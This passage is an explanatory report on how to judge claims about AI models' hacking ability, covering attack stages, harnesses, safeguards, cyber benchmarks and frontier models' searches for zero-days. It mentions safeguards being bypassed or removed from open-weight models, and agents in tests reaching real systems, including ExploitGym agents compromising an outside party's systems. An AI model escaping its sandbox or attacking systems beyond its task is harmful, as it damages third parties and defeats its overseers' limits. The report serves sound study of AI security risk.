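# Testing claims about AI hacking ability, and the risks of giving models broad access

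## What a claim about AI hacking ability says

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can read and write computer code. This ability helps programmers find mistakes in software before anyone abuses them, but it also helps attackers find those mistakes. Since 2023, AI developers, government bodies and security companies have tested how well models can hack. The public hears the results as short claims, such as that a model can find unknown security flaws or break into a company's network without human guidance. Developers rely on these results to decide what restrictions to put on a model, and governments rely on them to decide how urgently to warn organisations.

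On 1 December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests the most capable models, reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* that two OpenAI models had broken into a simulated company network without human help in every run they completed. The claim is accurate, but a reader still needs to know what the network was like, how many runs there were, what each run cost, and whether an ordinary OpenAI customer could repeat the result.

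### Flaws and exploits

Suppose a web browser mishandles one kind of image, so that a web page with such an image can read what the user has open in another tab. The mistake is a vulnerability, a flaw in software or its configuration that lets someone do what they should not be able to do. A page that triggers the mistake and copies out the contents of the other tab is an exploit, a working program or input that uses a vulnerability to achieve some effect. Some exploits give an attacker much more, up to control of the whole machine. Many vulnerabilities never yield a useful exploit, because an attacker cannot reach the faulty code or because another protection blocks the attack.

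The mistake is a zero-day as long as the browser's maintainers do not know about it, because they have had no days to fix it. Once someone discloses it, it becomes a known flaw, and it remains one even if half the users never install the fix.

Zero-days attract most of the attention, but most attackers seem to manage without them. Gooding, in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, reports that GPT-6 Astra found exploitable zero-days in browsers and operating systems on its own. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) described a marked rise since September in attacks that used AI, and said that none of the weaknesses involved was new. Two months earlier, the security writer Adrian Sanabria had seen no increase in zero-day use either.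 He guessed, in *There’s now a Cyber Weapon Index* (2026), that flaws several years old still work well enough for opportunistic attackers. A model that finds zero-days threatens even people who update promptly, but one that only exploits known flaws still threatens the many who do not.

### From a flaw to a damaged organisation

To do damage through a software vulnerability, someone has to find it, confirm that it is real, build an exploit, use the exploit to enter a network, move from the first machine to others, and reach a goal such as copying a customer database. *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), by the defence contractor Booz Allen, divides the later steps more finely. Its attacker scouts the target, gains entry, secures a lasting foothold, collects credentials, acquires higher privileges, moves to other systems and takes control, typically of the whole domain. A credential is a password,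 key or token that proves to a system that its holder is allowed to act. An attacker who already has one can often log in without using a vulnerability or an exploit.

"The model can hack" may mean success at any one of these steps, and each needs its own evidence. A model's report of a flaw counts as evidence only once an automatic check or the software's maintainers confirm it. Testers judge an exploit by running it against an ordinary copy of the program and looking for the effect. Entering a network is another step, and some well-known tests leave it out. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives AISI's results for two small, undefended simulated networks, where the model began each attempt with access to the network. Success there is evidence about moving through a network, but it is little evidence about getting into one and no evidence about doing so while somebody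 watches.

How much the choice of step matters is plain from the results that the testing firm Irregular published for GPT-6 Astra. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* the firm used separate sets of tasks for separate abilities. On short, well-defined challenges the model solved 20 of 22 at least once. On scenarios that require a whole attack from planning to recovery after setbacks, it succeeded 59% of the time on average. On a third set, built around real software and hardware, it solved 63% of the challenges that Irregular labels easy and none of the hardest grade. Someone quoting this one assessment could say that the model solves nearly everything, or a bit more than half, or nothing. (The labels need some care too: the model did better on "hard" challenges, at 39%, than on "medium" ones, at 30%.)

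An attack also needs all its steps to work. If a model gets through each of six steps half the time, and the steps are independent, only one attempt in 64 reaches the goal. Real agents can retry a failed step, which improves the odds, and a human partner can take over where the model is weak. Partial ability is therefore worth measuring, but a high score on one step is weak evidence that a model can complete the whole attack.

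### Skill and reach

A language model by itself produces text. To act on a computer, it needs software that passes its commands to tools, returns the results, keeps a memory of the work so far and supplies instructions. This software is called the harness (AISI and others also call it a scaffold), and a model that runs in a loop with tools over many steps is called an agent. The harness affects the score. For the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, AISI's staff spent two weeks improving the harness of one leading model, and its success rate on a set of practice tasks rose by nearly 10 percentage points, though the model had not changed. Booz Allen treats the model, harness, tools and degree of autonomy together as the unit of risk. That seems right, so a score without a description of the harness is incomplete.

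What an agent can do also depends on what its operators let it reach. Testers normally confine agents to a sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to limit what they can affect. If the sandbox holds, even a highly skilled agent can't damage anything outside it. But an agent of modest skill can do real harm if it has an internet connection and somebody's cloud password. Martin (2026) reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security tests in the summer of 2026, in most cases by basic means, including reusing exposed credentials. Those episodes are better evidence of how much access testers had allowed than of how skilled the models were.

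A deployed model's effect also differs from its ability because of cyber safeguards, which are trained refusals and filters that stop it from helping with attacks. These safeguards greatly change what a user sees. According to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026), GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI offers to defenders, responded to 95% of requests tied to advanced security work, while the ordinary GPT-5.6 Sol responded to 1.5%. These are response rates, so they do not show that either model would succeed in an attack.

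AISI disabled the safeguards for the test it reported in December, as testers often do to measure the most a model can do. The result therefore doesn't describe the public product, but it is still relevant to the public. By late 2025, AISI had found ways past the safeguards of every system it had tested. When OpenAI tried such attempts on Astra, the model refused 91.5% of them, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Anyone can also download an open-weight model, alter its files and remove its trained refusals for little money. In mid-2026, AISI found that the most cyber-capable open-weight models trailed the leading closed models by four to seven months. If that gap holds, a test without safeguards roughly shows what anyone will soon be able to run.

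### Five questions to ask

A reader can understand most of a claim about AI hacking ability by asking five questions: which step of an attack the model completed, what the target was, what help it had from humans, how much it cost, and how many of its attempts succeeded out of the total.

Few claims answer all five questions in one sentence, but one of AISI's does. AISI says that Claude Sonnet 4.5, given 2.5 million tokens (the units of text a model reads and writes) per task, would succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take a human expert 16 minutes, as long as the tasks resemble those in AISI's own collection.

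The December result, summarised in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, holds up fairly well under the same scrutiny. The step is long because the models had to find a path of attack through a company network and then exploit it, according to the abstract of AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). The target was also harder than AISI's earlier ones. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the institute spent five months designing, building and securing it, worked with the security firm SpecterOps, had the NCSC review the design and planted no route for the models to find. However, Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that no security team was watching and that a setup error gave the model a head start. Many real companies do have people watching, so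 the lack of a security team matters when applying the result to them.

The five hours in the headline refers to the fastest run, which took 5 hours and 18 minutes and about $50 of model usage. Constantin also reports the median run, which took 15.4 hours and $168. The median is the more useful figure, but both amounts are small compared with a skilled professional's wages, so the conclusion about cost still holds.

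GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 runs out of 12, and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. The word "finished" matters in any such claim because runs that stop early aren't counted. Twelve successes in a row are strong evidence of reliability, but by the usual statistical standard they are compatible with a true success rate as low as about 78%. Low success rates, in turn, are easy to underestimate. AISI reported that an earlier model, GPT-5.5, completed an easier network in 3 of 10 attempts. At a 30% success rate, ten independent attempts give a 97% chance of at least one success. Whether an attacker can risk ten attempts depends on the step. Someone looking for flaws in a downloaded copy of a program can fail a thousand times and lose only computing time, but someone inside a company's network may alert the defenders with the first mistake.

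Human help is the hardest of the five to state precisely. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes two cases that the developer Anthropic investigated. In early 2025 a criminal with limited technical skill used an AI coding agent to extort 17 organisations in a month, and remained heavily involved in directing the work. By November 2025 Anthropic was describing a Chinese state-sponsored group whose AI carried out 80 to 90% of the tactical operations. That percentage counts operations without weighting them by difficulty, so a campaign can be 90% automated and still need people to make the few decisions that the rest of the work depends on.

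The same paper collects the thresholds at which developers promise extra precautions. These are hard to compare because they specify different items on the list, so a model could meet one and fall well short of another. Amazon's specifies the human, a moderately skilled person whom the model helps to discover and exploit valuable new flaws. One of the start-up Magic's criteria is a tenfold fall in the cost of finding zero-days. Meta's threshold specifies the target, a fully patched corporate network, and OpenAI's Critical threshold specifies that no human intervenes.

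### Who does the testing

Developers test their own models first and know them best, but they have a stake in the results. An impressive result advertises the product, especially to security companies, but it may also oblige the developer to restrict the model or hold it back. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, notes in *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) that every member firm has published a framework naming advanced cyber threats as a key risk. The firms also decide for themselves when a model has reached a threshold, which is a good reason to want outside measurements too.

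Governments supply some of these. AISI is a directorate of the UK's science and technology department, and it says openly that it wants to influence how companies develop AI and to shape policy. It has no model to sell, but it does need developers to give it early access. The GPT-6.2 Astra it tested in November, for example, was a pre-release version. Its American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology. ExecutiveGov's *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* reports agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that support national security work. National rivalry is an obvious interest here. CAISI and AISI jointly tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and found it significantly below the newest leading models, in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment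 of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). That may well be correct, but it is also a finding that an American agency would be glad to make, and AISI's name on it adds credibility.

Outside firms such as Irregular bring specialist skill, but a firm that tests models under contract needs developers to keep hiring it. Other firms sell security, such as Booz Allen, a defence contractor. It concludes from its index of models that the United States must speed up its AI-based offence and defence, which is work it could win. These interests don't make the measurements wrong. Sanabria makes fun of the index's name in a post, but liked how straightforward its test was.

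University researchers usually have no stake in a particular model, so they are freer to criticize the whole field, though they tend to get access later and have less money for computing. Jackson and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, complain that many developers' thresholds rest solely on benchmarks or narrow scenarios, with weak links to real-world evidence.

The people who maintain software receive the reports of flaws and lose time over every false one, so they have good reason to reject bad work. When they accept a report and issue a fix, that is some of the best evidence that the flaw was real. Their workload is now very large. Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, said in November 2026 that the project behind the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, had patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities in the previous month (Martin, 2026, *UK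 faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Horne credited AI with speeding up both discovery and repair. The total doesn't show how many of those flaws a model found, or how many an attacker could have used.

### The rise since 2023

AISI's early figures are out of date, but they show where the present claims come from. In late 2023, models completed fewer than 9% of the institute's apprentice-level tasks, which suit a person with less than a year's experience. Two years later, the *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that the best models completed half of them. In 2025, AISI also tested the first model to finish any expert-level task, the kind that typically requires more than ten years' experience. The length of the tasks models could complete unaided, measured by the time a human expert would need, grew from under ten minutes in early 2023 to over an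 hour by mid-2025, and has since grown faster. In April 2026, AISI reported the first model to complete its simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. By July, the leading models were outpacing the older benchmarks, as Axios reported in *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026). Those benchmarks used isolated puzzles or tested whether models could rediscover flaws that someone had already fixed.

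## Benchmarks built from known flaws

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed way of scoring them, so testers can compare different models on the same work. Hacking benchmarks take their tasks mainly from hacking contest puzzles and from real vulnerabilities that someone has already found and fixed. Because the builders know what success looks like, they can write a checker, which automatically decides whether an attempt worked.

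The builders also decide what the agent starts with. It may get only the program, or it may also get a description of the flaw, an input that triggers it, or the patch that fixed it. Each extra item removes work that a real attacker might have to do, so two benchmarks built on the same flaws can measure different abilities.

### Puzzles and web applications

In a capture-the-flag puzzle, the organisers hide a string of text, the flag, behind a security weakness, and contestants solve the puzzle by submitting the string. *Cybench* (Zhang, Perry et al., 2024) collected 40 of these puzzles from four professional-level contests. The agent received a description, some files, a computer on which it could run commands and, in some puzzles, a server to attack. Grading only required comparing the submitted string with the flag. An agent is very unlikely to guess a flag, so a correct string is good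 evidence of success, though it doesn't show which weakness the agent used.

The contests also make it possible to compare models with people, because their records show how long the fastest team took on each puzzle. In Cybench these times range from two minutes to almost 25 hours. The best model of 2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, solved 17.5% of the puzzles in one attempt, and without hints no model solved a puzzle that had taken the fastest team more than 11 minutes. The agents had only 15 steps per puzzle, so these scores may understate what those models could do. Cybench tests both finding and exploiting flaws, but mostly in small programs designed to be solvable.

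*CVE-Bench* (Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on copies of 40 real web applications with critical flaws that had appeared in the US government's vulnerability database in May and June 2024. The agent attacked a running copy of the site and could pursue any of eight goals, such as reading a protected database table, logging in as the administrator or making the site stop responding. A checker on the same server looked for each of these effects. This tests the step in which an attacker breaks into a web application or disables it. In the easier version, the agent also got the public description of the flaw. The best system in that version, a team of agents with specialist tools, succeeded on 13% of the flaws within five attempts.

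Each of those 40 tasks took 5 to 24 hours of skilled work to prepare, which explains why such benchmarks are small. Their checkers are also harder to write correctly than a string comparison. According to *CyberEvolver* (2026), a later audit found problems in CVE-Bench's original scoring. Version 2.0 corrected them, and version 2.1.0 replaced one goal, uploading a file, with a harder one, running code on the server.

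*BountyBench* (Zhang, Ji et al., 2025) splits the work into three jobs. Its 40 flaws come from 25 systems whose owners had paid the finders between $10 and $30,485. In the Detect job, the agent gets the code and must find a flaw. The checker runs the agent's exploit against the current version and against versions with a known flaw repaired. If the exploit works on the current version but fails on a repaired one, it must depend on the repaired flaw. In the Exploit job, the agent is told what the flaw is and has to use it. For example, a flaw in Lunary, a platform for AI developers, let a user delete another user's project, and the agent has to use it to delete a particular project. In the Patch job, the agent has to repair the code so that a known exploit fails and the rest of the system still works.

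With up to three attempts, the best scores were 12.5% for Detect, 67.5% for Exploit and 90% for Patch. Different agents achieved the Detect and Exploit scores, so the gap between them isn't a clean measurement, but it suggests that in 2025 finding a flaw was much harder than exploiting it. The Patch score may overstate how well agents repair flaws, because a repair passes if it stops the one exploit that the researchers wrote, and a different exploit for the same flaw might still work.

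### Crashes and hard-to-reach code

Google's OSS-Fuzz service feeds enormous numbers of automatically generated inputs to open-source programs and records the ones that reveal memory errors. *CyberGym* (Wang, Shi et al., 2025) turned this record into 1,507 tasks from 188 projects, far more than would be practical to prepare by hand. The agent receives the source code from before the flaw was repaired and a description of the flaw, typically about two dozen words long. It must produce an input that crashes the old version under a memory-error detector but doesn't crash the repaired one.

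Maintainers reproduce a flaw from its description to confirm a report, and they do this as often as attackers. The task is hard because the programs are large, with a median of about 387,000 lines of code, but causing a crash is still far short of taking control of a machine. In the 2025 tests, Claude Sonnet 4 solved 17.9% of the tasks, and GPT-5 solved 22.0% of a smaller sample when it had more room to reason. The description helps a great deal, raising the share of flaws GPT-4.1 reproduced from 3.5% to about 9%.

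Running both versions stops an agent from scoring with an unrelated crash, but an agent that finds a different, genuine flaw gets no credit. Some inputs that Wang and colleagues' checker had rejected turned out to reveal zero-days or incomplete repairs. A successor, *CyberGym-E2E* (2026), adds discovery and repair to the tasks. Still, no benchmark of this kind can measure what share of a program's flaws a model finds, because nobody knows how many flaws the program has.

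*SWE-Test* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) makes that objection and avoids the problem by asking agents to reach a chosen part of a program's code rather than find a flaw. Each task uses a branch in a real program, a point where the code can go one of two ways, and the agent must write an input that sends the program the rarely taken way. Automated testing had already found such an input, so the researchers know one exists, but they keep it hidden. Agents tried the 60 tasks, drawn from 16 programs, once with only the source code and once with a tool that reported how close each input had come.

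Qwen3.8-Max with the feedback tool had the best pass rate, at 55.0%. Across seven models in the same harness, the average rose from 19.3% without feedback to 36.4% with it. Even with feedback, agents had more trouble working out what the relevant code required than finding it. They reached the right function in 75% of attempts, but met the exact condition that guards the branch in fewer than half of those.

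All seven models come from the Chinese DeepSeek, GLM, Kimi and Qwen families, so 55.0% doesn't measure the limit of the strongest closed models. The task is also only one part of finding vulnerabilities, since most branches contain no flaw. It still seems to matter, because when Shi and colleagues let five models explore 11 programs for 12 hours each with no set target, the models found 13 distinct bugs that the researchers could confirm.

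### Working exploits

By 2026, testers could no longer learn enough about the most dangerous models by having them reproduce crashes. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) goes a step further than CyberGym. The agent receives the source code, a description of a known flaw and an input that already triggers it, and must turn that input into an exploit that runs code without permission. The 898 tasks include 520 flaws in ordinary programs, 185 in V8 (the engine that runs JavaScript in Chrome) and 193 in the Linux kernel. The benchmark places a flag where only a successful exploit can reach it. A second AI agent then reads the record of the attempt and judges whether the exploit used the intended flaw.

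Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic offered only to selected organisations, scored highest with 157 successes. GPT-5.5 had 120. These figures come from single two-hour attempts, with the models' safeguards off and the targets' standard defences disabled. When the researchers turned the defences on and repeated the tasks that each model had solved, Mythos Preview succeeded on 45 and GPT-5.5 on 21. These lower numbers are a better starting point for assessing attacks on properly configured software.

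Other features of the design lower the score. Mythos Preview captured 226 flags and GPT-5.5 captured 210, but the judge rejected many of these because the agent had used a different flaw from the one being tested. That rule is right for a defender deciding which flaw to repair first, but the flag count is a better measure of whether the model can take over the program. Nobody knows how many of the 898 flaws an attacker could exploit, so a perfect score may be impossible.

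The judge itself seems fairly reliable. On 58 attempts that human experts had labelled, one AI judge agreed with them every time and the other, based on Claude, 56 times. Both of Claude's mistakes were too lenient, and Claude was the only judge of Mythos Preview's attempts, so the 157 may be slightly generous. (The flag is no guarantee that an agent stays inside the test, either: OpenAI disclosed that agents running ExploitGym had compromised an outside party's systems.)

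*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) uses fewer targets and gives credit for partial progress. All 41 of its flaws are in V8, with its normal defences on. The agent gets the source code, a description and the patch, and has 300 turns, each with one round of reasoning and one use of a tool. The checker tests for 16 separate achievements in five levels. It uses new random values each time, so an agent can't pass by printing a prepared answer.

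| What the agent achieved | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Ran the faulty code | 41 | 41 |
| Triggered the flaw | 37 | 27 |
| Gained some control of memory inside V8's protective barrier | 35 | 13 |
| Gained access to memory outside the barrier | 21 | 2 |
| Redirected the program | 18 | 1 |
| Ran code of its choice | 18 | 0 |

Each count is the number of flaws, out of 41, on which at least one of three runs got that far. (The last two rows together form the top level.) One model takes control of the engine on 18 flaws and the other on none, but a benchmark that stopped at the crash would show only a moderate difference, 37 to 27. GPT-5.5 did run its own code on one flaw when it used OpenAI's coding harness, but none of the other seven publicly available models managed it in any setting. Because crash counts alone can understate such differences, *Stopping Is Not the Limit* (2026),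 which uses the same benchmark, separately reports how often agents reach the top two levels.

Mythos Preview's runs cost $204 on average and GPT-5.5's $51. Google offers $10,000 to the first person who submits a working exploit for one of these flaws, so the price of a run is unlikely to deter anyone with access to a model that can write such an exploit.

### One attempt or many

On V8 flaws alone, Mythos Preview succeeded on 38 of 185 (21%) in ExploitGym, and on 17 of those once the defences were on. In ExploitBench, it succeeded on 18 of 41 (44%) with the defences on from the start. Both papers appeared in May 2026, and the higher rate reflects differences between the benchmarks rather than an improvement in the model. ExploitBench gives the agent the patch, allows three runs, and includes only flaws for which Google would pay for an exploit, whereas ExploitGym includes many crashes that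 may not be exploitable.

The number of attempts alone can change a score enormously. Testers write pass@1 for the chance that a single attempt solves a task, and pass@k for the chance that at least one of k attempts does. If they have made n attempts at a task and c of them succeeded, they can estimate

pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The bottom of the fraction counts every possible group of k attempts from the n, and the top counts the groups that contain only failures. Subtracting the fraction from 1 leaves the share of groups with at least one success.

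If an agent succeeds in 3 of 10 attempts, the formula gives 1 − 7/10 for a single attempt, so pass@1 is 30%. Of the 252 ways to choose five of the same ten attempts, 21 contain only failures, so pass@5 is 1 − 21/252, or about 92%.

The 92% is a rough estimate because it comes from only ten runs. If the true success rate were exactly 30%, at least one of five fresh attempts would succeed about 83% of the time. The formula gives the right answer on average over many repetitions of the experiment, but the estimate from any one set of ten runs can be too high or too low.

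Pass@5, or even pass@100, is the relevant measure when an attacker can retry in private on a copy of the program, while pass@1 is relevant when the attacker gets a single try at a live system. Many attacks involve both situations, because the attacker prepares at length in private and then uses the exploit once, when it has to work. For those attacks, a high pass@k on building the exploit is worrying only if the finished exploit is also reliable.

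Readers also can't calculate pass@k for a whole benchmark from its average pass@1. A model that solves every task 30% of the time has the same average as one that always solves three tasks in ten and never solves the other seven. Five attempts raise the first model's score to about 83% but leave the second's at 30%. Real models fall between these extremes. On the 18 ExploitBench flaws where Mythos Preview ran its own code, it typically did so in two of the three runs, so its successes there were mostly repeatable.

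### Scores near 100%

A benchmark is saturated once the best models solve nearly all of it, so their scores no longer show which is stronger. Hacking benchmarks have saturated quickly. The best score on CVE-Bench was 13% in March 2025, and *CyberEvolver* lists a result of 90% for OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026. The later score used version 1.0, which has the scoring problems that the audit found, so some of the rise may be spurious, though it is unlikely that most of it is.

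CyberGym continued to distinguish between models for somewhat longer. In April 2026, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) still cited CyberGym results as evidence of a substantial gap between Mythos Preview and the company's next-best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

Scores rose faster on ExploitBench, which Lee and Brumley published in mid-May 2026. The best model they tested could use fewer than half of the flaws to run its own code. On 1 September, OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra had scored 100%. That result used the access OpenAI gives to approved defenders, not the ordinary product.

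A perfect score shows that a model can do the hardest task in the set, but not how much more it can do. It is also a reason to suspect that the model had seen the answers.

### Memory or skill

Contamination is the presence of a test's questions or answers in a model's training data. Benchmarks of known flaws are especially prone to it, because disclosure puts the flaw, the patch and often a detailed account of the exploit online. Shi and colleagues cite an estimate that solution leakage affected about 14% of one leading model's results on InterCode-CTF, an older set of puzzles.

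Researchers can look for contamination by comparing a model's success rate on flaws that became public before its training data ended with its rate on flaws that became public afterwards. Wang and colleagues did this for CyberGym with four models and found no statistically significant difference. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's rates were reassuringly similar, at 11.9% before and 12.5% after. GPT-4.1's rate fell from 9.7% to 5.6%, a large drop, but there were only 142 later flaws, so chance could explain it. The test would detect heavy memorisation but could easily miss a moderate amount.

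Lee and Brumley instead tried to stop models from passing by copying published exploits. Their checker makes random changes, so a value copied from a published exploit fails. This happened to 429 submissions in the main experiment. But a model that remembers the general method can still pass by adapting it to the new values. Lee and Brumley saw models use general techniques this way, much as a human expert would, and they don't claim to have ruled out memorisation in every case.

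OpenAI had the same worry about Astra's perfect score. It built a new version of ExploitBench from 20 serious V8 flaws that became public between June and August 2026, so that Astra was much less likely to have learned about them in training. On this set, Astra ran its own code much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and used far less text.

A model that scores lower on new flaws than on old ones may be remembering the old ones, but the new flaws may also be harder. V8's developers keep strengthening its defences, and researchers (now with AI's help) keep removing the easier flaws, so the ones that surface in 2026 may take more work to exploit than those from 2024. Luck also affects the scores, since on 20 tasks a model with a true success rate of 50% could easily score anywhere from 30% to 70%.

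Testers need a second measure of difficulty to tell confidently how much of the gap comes from memory and how much from harder flaws. They could time human experts as they exploit flaws from both sets. Or they could run a model whose training ended before either set became public. If that model also does worse on the new flaws, the new flaws are harder, and only the additional drop in the newer model's score points to memory.

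Some evidence suggests that Astra's ability doesn't rest mainly on memory. During the test on the new flaws, it discovered two zero-days in V8 and used them in an exploit. It couldn't have remembered these because no public account of them existed. Its lead over GPT-5.6 Sol on recent flaws is further evidence of this. Contamination probably inflates the 100% score somewhat, but it is unlikely to explain the jump from earlier models.

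### Live contests

Organisers of hacking contests write new puzzles for each event, so a model that enters can't have memorised the solutions. For *GPT-5 at CTFs* (2025), Reworr, Petrov and Volkov entered GPT-5 in three of that year's contests. In one of the year's most highly rated contests, it finished 25th of the 368 teams that solved at least one puzzle, between the teams then ranked third and seventh in the world.

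The researchers gave each puzzle to ChatGPT or to OpenAI's coding tool. If ChatGPT's solution failed, they showed it the error message, so a person relayed messages but the model did the solving. GPT-5's rank also depends on which teams are counted. If the count includes every registered team, even those that solved nothing, GPT-5 would be ahead of 97%.

Anthropic entered Claude in seven contests between February and June 2025, with mixed results. Claude came 297th of 10,460 teams in a contest for high-school students. It solved nothing in two of the hardest events, PlaidCTF and the qualifier for DEF CON's contest, though about 70% of the teams in PlaidCTF didn't either. In a contest among technology companies, it solved 13 of 30 puzzles within an hour and then only two more in two days.

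These results are now mainly of historical interest, since models have improved so much. Contests remain a good check on contamination, but they are a poor way to measure progress because the next model will face different puzzles and opponents.

### What a benchmark leaves out

In all of these tests, someone else has chosen the target. A real attacker has to decide which company is worth attacking, which of its programs are reachable and which of those are likely to contain a useful flaw. Even in BountyBench's Detect job, the agent knows that the system contains a flaw, which helps because it gives the agent a reason to keep looking.

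Building a benchmark from known flaws also hides the problem of false reports. When every task contains a flaw, an agent never gets credit for correctly reporting that there is nothing wrong. In ExploitGym, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro often stopped early because they had concluded that nobody could exploit the flaw. Some of those conclusions may have been right, but all counted as failures. Wrong answers carry almost no penalty. ExploitBench lets an agent consult the checker as often as it likes, and only the best results count. Outside a benchmark, a maintainer who receives twenty reports, of which one is real, has to investigate all twenty.

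The checkers also require only a demonstration. Lee and Brumley point out that their benchmark doesn't test whether an exploit can get past security software or still works when the attacker is unsure which version the victim runs. No defender notices the failed attempts, blocks the agent or installs the patch halfway through, so an agent can crash its target hundreds of times and start again from a clean copy.

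## Searches for unknown flaws in real software

A flaw that nobody has reported can't be in a model's training data, so testers who worry about contamination now look for new flaws in software that people use. Anthropic switched to this method with Claude Mythos Preview because the model had solved nearly all of its older tests. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) also saw signs that the model was drawing on memory when it worked on known flaws. It sometimes referred to published walkthroughs when they asked it to exploit old vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel.

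It can be hard to tell whether a flaw was unknown. Patrick Garrity (2026) of the security company VulnCheck reviewed the findings that Anthropic had made public by early September 2026. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, he counted 18 that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them. The model may have found some of these before they were patched, but the reporting dates don't show whether it did.

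Searches for unknown flaws are also harder to score than benchmarks because, without a list of right answers, someone has to check every report.

### From a suspicion to a repair

Carlini and colleagues put each program and its source code in a sandbox without internet access and gave the model a prompt of about a paragraph asking it to find a vulnerability. The model first rated every file from 1 to 5 for how likely it was to contain an interesting flaw. Copies of the agent then each took a different file, starting with the most promising ones. Each copy read the code, ran the program to check for suspected flaws, and finished with either a bug report or a statement that it had found nothing.

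An automatic checker can do most of the verification for memory errors, which occur when a program reads or writes outside the space it has reserved. A tool called AddressSanitizer stops the program when this happens, so a flaw that a model has only imagined won't produce a crash report. Anthropic sent Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, 112 bugs that the earlier model Claude Opus 4.6 had found, and all were real. However, the checker confirms only that the program misbehaved. The crash may depend on a setting that nobody uses or an input that no attacker could deliver.

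Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that their near-perfect check doesn't work for logic flaws, where the program does something it shouldn't without crashing. For example, a login page might let a stranger in without a password. An agent can sometimes demonstrate the problem by logging in as the stranger, but somebody still has to decide what the program was supposed to allow. This is obvious for a login page but often unclear for the rules by which one server trusts another.

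Next, a fresh copy of Mythos Preview reads the report and judges whether the flaw is real and interesting. This removes many trivial findings, such as a fault that affects one user in a million. But the reviewer is the same model as the finder, so it may misread the code in the same way.

Anthropic then pays six outside security firms to reproduce findings, rate their severity and write reports for the maintainers. According to Anthropic's (2026) dashboard, the firms had reviewed 6,376 findings by 2 November 2026 and confirmed 94.2% of them. The confirmed findings include flaws that someone else had already reported and flaws that the maintainers don't intend to fix. Human review is slow. Anthropic sent 3,225 of its 5,087 reports to maintainers without this outside check, in some cases because the maintainers had asked for everything at once.

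The maintainers make the final judgment on a reported flaw, because they know best what their software is supposed to guarantee its users. They may decide that a real bug isn't a security problem, or be too busy to answer. Careful maintainers also fix bugs that no attacker could use, so even a fix doesn't prove that a flaw was dangerous.

### The April 2026 assessment

In April 2026, Anthropic announced that Mythos Preview had found thousands of zero-days, many of them critical. Carlini and colleagues published the supporting evidence the same day.

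One test used about a thousand open-source projects from OSS-Fuzz, Google's automated testing service. Each model made one attempt at each of roughly 7,000 entry points, the places where a program takes in outside data. The testers graded the worst crash from each attempt on a scale from tier 1, a basic crash, to tier 5, complete control over what the program does next. Opus 4.6 and the smaller Sonnet 4.6 each reached tier 1 in 150 to 175 cases, tier 2 about 100 times and tier 3 once. Mythos Preview caused 595 crashes at tiers 1 and 2, a handful at tiers 3 and 4, and ten at tier 5.

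The new model did two to four times as well as the old ones at the bottom of the scale, depending on whether the earlier counts overlap. The count at the top rose from zero to ten. Ten out of 7,000 is a low rate, but all ten targets were fully patched, and Google's service has tested these programs heavily for years, so most of the easy crashes were already gone.

The Firefox trial measured how well models could exploit flaws. Opus 4.6 had found a set of flaws in the part of Firefox 147 that runs JavaScript, the programming language of web pages. Anthropic asked it to turn them into working exploits, and it succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. In the same experiment, Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times. In another 29 attempts it got partway, gaining control of some of the processor's working values.

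The 181 counts successful attempts, and more than one may have used the same flaw. The target was a test program that imitated one part of Firefox, without the browser's sandbox and other layers of defence, which a real attacker would also have to get through. Both models faced the same target, so the trial is still strong evidence of a large improvement between them, but it is much weaker evidence about how often Mythos Preview could break into somebody's browser.

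Carlini and colleagues say that the exploits they describe for zero-days worked with all defences on. The clearest example is a 17-year-old flaw in the FreeBSD operating system that let an attacker on the internet take full control of some file servers. The model found and exploited it in several hours with no human help after the first request. The exploit was easier because several of FreeBSD's usual protections did not cover that piece of code.

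The other examples vary widely in severity. A 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg could crash the program, but the testers doubted that anyone could do much more with it. In a program that cloud companies use to keep customers apart, the model found a memory error but couldn't build a working exploit. It also found many memory flaws in the Linux kernel, some of which an attacker could trigger remotely. Several thousand scans produced no working remote exploit, but the model did build nearly a dozen exploits that let someone with an ordinary account take over the machine. For the most serious browser attacks, Anthropic's researchers worked with the model to extend what it had built alone.

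### From 198 reports to thousands of flaws

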